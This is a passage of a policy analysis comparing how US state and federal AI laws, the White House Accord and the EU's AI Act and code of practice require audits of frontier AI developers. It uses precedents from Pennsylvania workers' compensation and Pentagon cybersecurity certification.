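A dynamic reference avoids obsolete criteria but gives a private body power over people's legal rights. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law had doctors assess a worker's impairment from an injury using "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. If the score fell below 50%, the employer could have the worker reclassified as partially disabled, and payments for partial disability stop after 500 weeks.

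When the state passed this rule in 1996, the association's guide was in its fourth edition. By the time Mary Ann Protz's employer sought to reclassify her, doctors were using the sixth edition, and one doctor gave her a score of 10%. In 2017, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down the whole assessment procedure in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*. The court objected that legislators had let the association set the formula however it chose, without guiding principles or safeguards against arbitrary changes.

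The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition and lowering the threshold from 50% to 35%, which made it harder to reclassify workers. Pennsylvania thus moved from a dynamic reference, which let the criteria become tougher or weaker without a vote, to a static one, which doesn't update automatically.

Other courts are more permissive, and a legislature can reduce the legal risk by keeping control of revisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit write standards for AI auditors, subject to final government approval. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's auditing standards already need SEC approval before they take effect. Approval takes time, but an agency can usually act faster than a legislature, and the public has a chance to object.

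### Waiting for a standards body: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, much as EU law regulates product safety, leaving the technical detail to "harmonised" standards from European standards bodies. It handles general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately through a code of practice.

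In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready.

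The EU postponed the duties instead, by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by a year for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

The postponement reduced the law's coverage, because no company has to meet the delayed high-risk duties during those months, but it didn't lower the level that companies must eventually reach. The Act lets most companies assess their own high-risk systems. Makers of some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need an outside assessor unless they apply harmonised standards or equivalent official specifications, so the arrival of the standards will make it easier for them to choose self-assessment.

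This case gives some support to the industry associations that want legislators to wait for settled standards, because a law can't make the members of a technical committee agree by its deadline. But the standards bodies might have moved even more slowly if no law had depended on their work. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late, so there was an alternative to delaying the duties. A legislature that delegates the drafting should decide in advance which requirements will apply if the drafters are late.

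### Too few assessors: the Pentagon's contractors

The US Defense Department had a detailed standard for its suppliers' cybersecurity and still struggled to introduce audits. Since the end of 2017, it had required contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information to follow 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. Contractors vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not applying the requirements consistently.

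In January 2020, the department published the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It had five levels, and contractors would need an approved outside assessor even for the lowest. Small companies objected to the cost, and hardly any assessors existed yet. In November 2021, the department announced a simpler version with three levels. Its final programme rule, published in October 2024, estimated how many companies would fall into each:

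| Level | Requirements | Who checks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year | 139,000 |
| 2, less sensitive contracts | 110 | The company itself, every three years | 4,000 |
| 2, most contracts | 110 | An approved outside assessor, every three years | 77,000 |
| 3 | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors | 1,500 |

The department loosened the requirements for outside assessment most. About 65% of the companies in the table assess themselves, whereas the original plan required an outside assessor for all of them. The criteria became slightly less demanding, because the new version dropped the 20 practices that the old middle level had added to NIST's 110. The department also now lets a company at level 2 pass conditionally with certain less important gaps, which it must fix within 180 days.

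This was a reasonable way to ration assessors. A level 1 company doesn't handle the more sensitive information, so a bad self-assessment does less harm. A senior official must also confirm compliance every year, and the government can sue a company that lies about it. Even after the cut, companies would need 77,000 outside assessments every three years, or about 25,700 a year. If there were 100 approved assessment firms, each would have to complete almost five a week.

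The department also phased in the requirement. Contracts under the final rules could begin to demand self-assessments on 10 November 2025, almost six years after the first version. Outside assessments, the main reason for the programme, were to follow a year later, with full coverage in November 2028.

Even then, the criteria were out of date. NIST published a new edition of its requirements in May 2024, but the programme rule names the previous one. NIST is a public agency, so the department had no constitutional reason not to follow its latest text. The department chose stability, which spares contractors from changing their systems halfway through an assessment.

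Frontier AI has far fewer companies to audit, so a shortage of assessors need not force a legislature to accept self-assessment. The legislature could require an outside audit of every large developer, starting at AAL-1. But each audit needs a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. He also thinks auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents alone are as useless as none. A few audits on that scale could occupy most of the qualified people.

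### How long the models will wait

Sixteen months is a long time in AI, though not unusual for a standards committee. Brundage and colleagues count a model as "frontier" only if its performance is at most a year behind the best. If progress continues, the best model on 2 August 2026 will no longer qualify when the EU's postponed duties begin. A late standard could still be useful for the hiring and lending systems that those duties cover, because companies may keep using older models in them. It would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a new frontier model.

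METR measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found one version of this measure doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 14 times longer during a 16-month delay. The trend may not hold, and METR considers its current tests unreliable for tasks above 16 hours. But auditors have the same problem if their tests can no longer measure the best models.

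CMMC took longer still. The Defense Department published the first version before OpenAI announced GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. An AI audit law on the same schedule could take effect with tests designed for systems no longer in use.

Some parts of an audit age more slowly. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how fast each part of a company changes. An auditor might study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor deployed models continuously. A statute could safely fix the duties that change slowly, such as who must be audited, what auditors may see and when they must return. An agency could approve changes to the auditing rules, and auditors could choose the tests for each model.

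A certificate could also name the model version and safeguards that the auditor examined, and expire if the developer changed either enough to affect the audit's result. Developers then couldn't rely on an old audit for a new model, and legislators wouldn't have to predict which tests the new model needs. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of a change large enough to require another audit. Developers who decide this for themselves can call a major change minor and keep the certificate. If every small update requires another audit, auditors will spend their time renewing certificates instead of looking for new dangers.

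## What Illinois, Congress, the White House and the EU ask of AI auditors

Illinois lets a developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, if it publishes how it decides. A bill in Congress would have a federal official write the criteria instead. Similarly, some of these laws and proposals have an auditor check only whether a company kept its own promises, while others have an outsider also judge whether those promises make its models safe enough.

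### What the Illinois auditor checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification.

The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed applies to developers that have more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that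 the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An auditor could therefore ignore a model's discrimination against thousands of job applicants, the kind of gap that worries CDT.

The developer chooses its auditor, which needs no state license or approval but must have "demonstrated competence". That includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring such people as subcontractors. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits like those METR accepted from OpenAI would count. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client or bar the auditor from selling that client other services. It does require the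 auditor to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

The auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so an auditor could satisfy it without the interviews and system access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2. The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and security, but they would make it slow to check thousands of pages of test records.

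The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on safety frameworks, and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and name the people who carried it out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

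The Act doesn't penalize a developer for receiving a critical audit report. But the Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about its safety work or breaks its own framework, and a critical report would help prove the case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalties for auditors, and people harmed by a violation can't use it to sue.

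The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028. The Act gives no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't specify the period it must cover, so the public may have to wait until late 2028 or later to read the first report.

### How a weak framework could pass and a strict one fail

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, train models that are equally good at hacking. Alder promises in its framework that an outside consultant will spend two days testing each new model's safeguards, and that it will treat a model as potentially catastrophic only if the model could shut down a national power grid. Birch promises in its framework that two outside teams will attack the safeguards for 30 days, and that it will delay the release if either team gets through.

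Alder carries out its two days of testing and releases its model. Birch's teams find nothing in 20 days, and Birch releases its model early because a rival has just launched one. The auditors report that Alder substantially complied with the Act, while Birch deviated materially from its framework. Birch could face a penalty of up to $1 million even though it tested its safeguards for ten times as long as Alder did.

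The word "substantially" would probably protect Birch if it had stopped after 29 days. But the penalty clause omits that word and applies to any developer that "fails to comply" with its framework, so the Attorney General could in theory pursue a deviation that the auditor considered minor.

Birch could also have changed its framework before the release, cutting the promise from 30 days to 20. If it had then published the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change, the auditor would have had no deviation to report. The Act lets Birch weaken its promise but requires it to do so publicly. The safest framework for any developer is a vague one, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is very hard to break.

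The Act does set some minimum content that Alder has to satisfy. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards
- reviewing those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
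- updating the framework
- securing model weights
- responding to incidents
- making sure staff follow the framework
- managing risks from in-house use

If Alder left out in-house use, the auditor would have to report it. A strict auditor could also argue that Alder's threshold doesn't meet the Act's requirement to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a model could cause that much harm without being able to shut down a national grid.

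Alder could fix this by copying the legal definition into its framework and still test for only two days. The Act requires developers to describe their approach to safeguards but doesn't require a particular level of protection. Alder can't claim without a reasonable basis that two days of testing makes its models safe, because the Act prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it could truthfully describe a poor approach to all ten topics and pass.

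The Act requires the auditor to make recommendations only on how the developer could better ensure compliance. An auditor may add that two days is too short, but the Act does not require the developer to commission that opinion.

The Act holds auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't define the phrase or name a document that sets the standards out. An accounting firm might argue that its profession's rules for financial audits apply, while a technical evaluator might prefer the levels that AVERI proposed. Until a court or the profession settles which standards apply, two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have followed the Act.

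### The Great American AI Act draft

Under a proposal in Congress, auditors would have judged whether Alder's two days were enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support it.

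The draft used the same computing power and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Each large developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment, and the IVO would have assessed it every six months. The IVO would have checked whether the developer followed its framework and judged whether the framework, the developer's governance and its safeguards were adequate. The developer would have had to give the IVO access to its staff, systems and records.

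The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Center could grant a licence only if it found every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This scheme resembles the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

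The outcome was an "acceptable" level of risk reduction, which the draft defined as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is more specific than the first version of SB 813, which left "acceptable mitigation of risk" largely undefined, but it could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $300 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion (0.01 × $10 trillion), so on a simple reading the model passes. If the expected benefits were $1.1 trillion, it would pass even with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

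An IVO could read the definition more strictly, because it refers to the "probability and magnitude" of benefits and risks without a rule for combining them. But estimating the benefits or the risks would involve a lot of guesswork, and the developer would have a strong interest in high estimates of the benefits.

If the IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to explain what it intended to do. The IVO would then give a signed opinion on whether those plans were enough. The draft set penalties for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, failing to report or keep records, and misleading the Center, but not for ignoring the IVO's recommendations. The Center could, however, have written regulations on when corrections were compulsory. The IVO would have to alert the US Attorney General within seven days if a developer's violation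 posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The penalties were much higher than in Illinois because each day of a violation counted separately. A developer that went a year without an auditor could owe up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the public would have learned less from the audits, because the IVO's reports would have gone to the Center, which would have published only summaries of findings across companies. Illinois requires each developer to publish a redacted report.

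The draft also protected IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This might have persuaded more organisations to become auditors and prevented the defensive caution that rating agencies showed after the Dodd-Frank Act. But it would also have given IVOs less reason to be careful, since the main risk of sloppy work would have been losing their licence. IVOs would still have had a reason to be lenient, because developers could choose which one assessed them.

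For three years, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still have enforced laws on how companies release or use models, and laws that apply to everyone. SB 315 covers both the development and the release of models, so courts might have had to decide which of its audit requirements were still enforceable. The federal audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audits weren't due for a year, so developers could have expected only about two years of audits.

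In June 2026, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. Nobody introduced it as a bill in that form.

### The FRONTIER Act

The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Obernolte and Trahan revised the part on frontier AI and introduced it as a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and by September it listed no further action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027.

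The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) splits the work of the IVO between two kinds of audit:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI development spending over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit of whether the developer follows its framework | The same audit, plus an IVO's judgement of adequacy at least every six months |
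| Who can do it | Any competent auditor without a financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO for the judgement of adequacy |

The bill requires audits only of developers that exceed both its revenue and its spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from both kinds of audit, as it would be in Illinois. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because either high revenue or high spending is enough. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller developers.

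The annual audit requirement copies much of the Illinois wording but adds access to staff and systems for the auditor. It replaces "generally accepted auditing standards" with the even less specific "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". The audit covers only whether the developer follows its framework, whereas in Illinois the auditor also checks whether the developer meets its other duties, such as publishing reports on new models.

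To deal with weak frameworks, the bill would instead create minimum requirements. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set them within 180 days of enactment and then review them at least once a year. If the Under Secretary required 20 days of outside testing, Alder's two-day promise would be illegal. But the Under Secretary would decide how strict the requirements are, and could set detailed limits or merely ask for longer descriptions. The bill also doesn't expressly require the annual auditor to check the framework against them, so officials might have to do that themselves.

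For very large developers, the IVO would apply the draft's test of benefits against risks. Its reports would reach the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before officials saw them. Under the draft, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, which might have discouraged it from reporting a problem that the developer refused to fix. The FRONTIER Act corrects this by letting the IVO keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

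The judgement of adequacy might not come for a long time. Developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the first licence took a year, very large developers would have had until 1 January 2029. Tying the deadline to the first licence is a reasonable way to avoid forcing developers to hire unqualified auditors, but the duty would never begin if the government licensed no IVOs.

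The sponsors present the bill as a replacement for conflicting state rules, and in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters praised its uniform standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a way to report matters for audits too, since an employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a developer's records are incomplete.

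Replacing the Illinois audit with this bill would probably make the rules stricter for very large developers, because somebody would then judge whether their frameworks were good enough. For other developers, the effect would depend on the minimum requirements. Even if Congress left state law alone, a federal audit could replace the Illinois one. If officials find that federal rules include equivalent audits and incident reporting, a developer can choose to follow those rules instead, and breaking them would then violate the Illinois Act.

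### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It is also unlikely to count in Illinois as an equivalent federal rule, because the federal document must require audits.

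After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines of the end of December for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies could have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to work from whatever policies a company already has. If each company then writes its own minimum standards, it could pass its audit by promising little, as in Illinois.

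One critic objects that the Accord leaves auditors unaccredited, so a company could choose a firm that no outside body has examined. The critic sells AI audits and could gain if accreditation kept cheaper rivals out. The objection is still fair, but accreditation alone would not solve the problem, since Gujarat's pollution auditors were officially certified and still made up readings.

The Accord's main advantage is speed, because a company that wants a serious audit can get one without waiting for legislation. Other companies may then find it awkward to refuse. Vogel's work on voluntary codes suggests that this pressure will work best on companies that expect a law if they fail, but the President has repeatedly said that he does not want to slow the industry.

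### The EU's code of practice

The European Union focuses on testing the model itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to give developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

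Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign still have to obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. The tests cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. This rule helps keep the tests useful, because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them.

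Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This is sensible for a smaller version of an existing model, but a new model that scores well above its predecessor on dangerous tasks should not qualify. The developer makes the comparison, at least initially.

A developer can also go without an outside evaluator if it looked early and found nobody qualified. One example in the code is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the EU's AI Office why it had no evaluator.

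Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there must find an auditor. The EU's approach avoids creating a market for unqualified auditors, but it may reward developers who don't search hard for a qualified one. The difference will matter less as more evaluators enter the field.

The code's role for outsiders narrowed during drafting. The third draft, published in March 2025, called for independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final code requires only the evaluations. An outsider who assesses the whole risk can judge whether a developer's safeguards and release decision make sense given the results, while an evaluator might only report what the model did in the tests. The narrower requirement is easier to carry out and still has outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities, which an Illinois auditor could leave unexamined. Alder would have to allow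 those tests, but the outsiders would not necessarily judge its framework.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which lets it recheck a developer's results.

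### The instruments compared

The table applies the four counts of stringency to each instrument and to California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its two kinds of audit differ so much.

| Instrument and status | Criteria | Membership | Depth of checking | Consequences of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Describe an approach to ten topics and follow it | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue; no approval of auditors | Yearly; access to materials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; redacted report published |
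| Great American AI Act; discussion draft | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Same revenue threshold; licensed IVOs | Every six months; access to records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules; no listed penalty for ignoring advice |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit; bill in committee | Follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; no approval of auditors | Yearly; access to records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day; redacted report published |
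| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment; bill in committee | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years; licensed IVOs | At least every six months; access to records, staff and systems | Report goes straight to the government; a failing IVO can lose its licence |
| White House Accord; signed September 2026 | Internal controls, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | Six companies that volunteered; no accreditation of auditors | An external auditor, due by the end of December 2026 | No legal penalty |
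| EU code of practice; published July 2025 | Keep systemic risks acceptable | Developers that sign; evaluators must be qualified and independent | Outside tests of the model, with two exceptions | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 813; signed September 2026 | Auditors propose their own methods | Voluntary for developers; state-approved IVOs | Depends on the IVO's approved methods | Courts may consider the audit; the state can suspend an IVO |
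| California AB 1405; signed September 2026 | None for AI systems | Sellers of covered audits must register from January 2029 | None set for AI systems | No penalty for a developer that has no audit |
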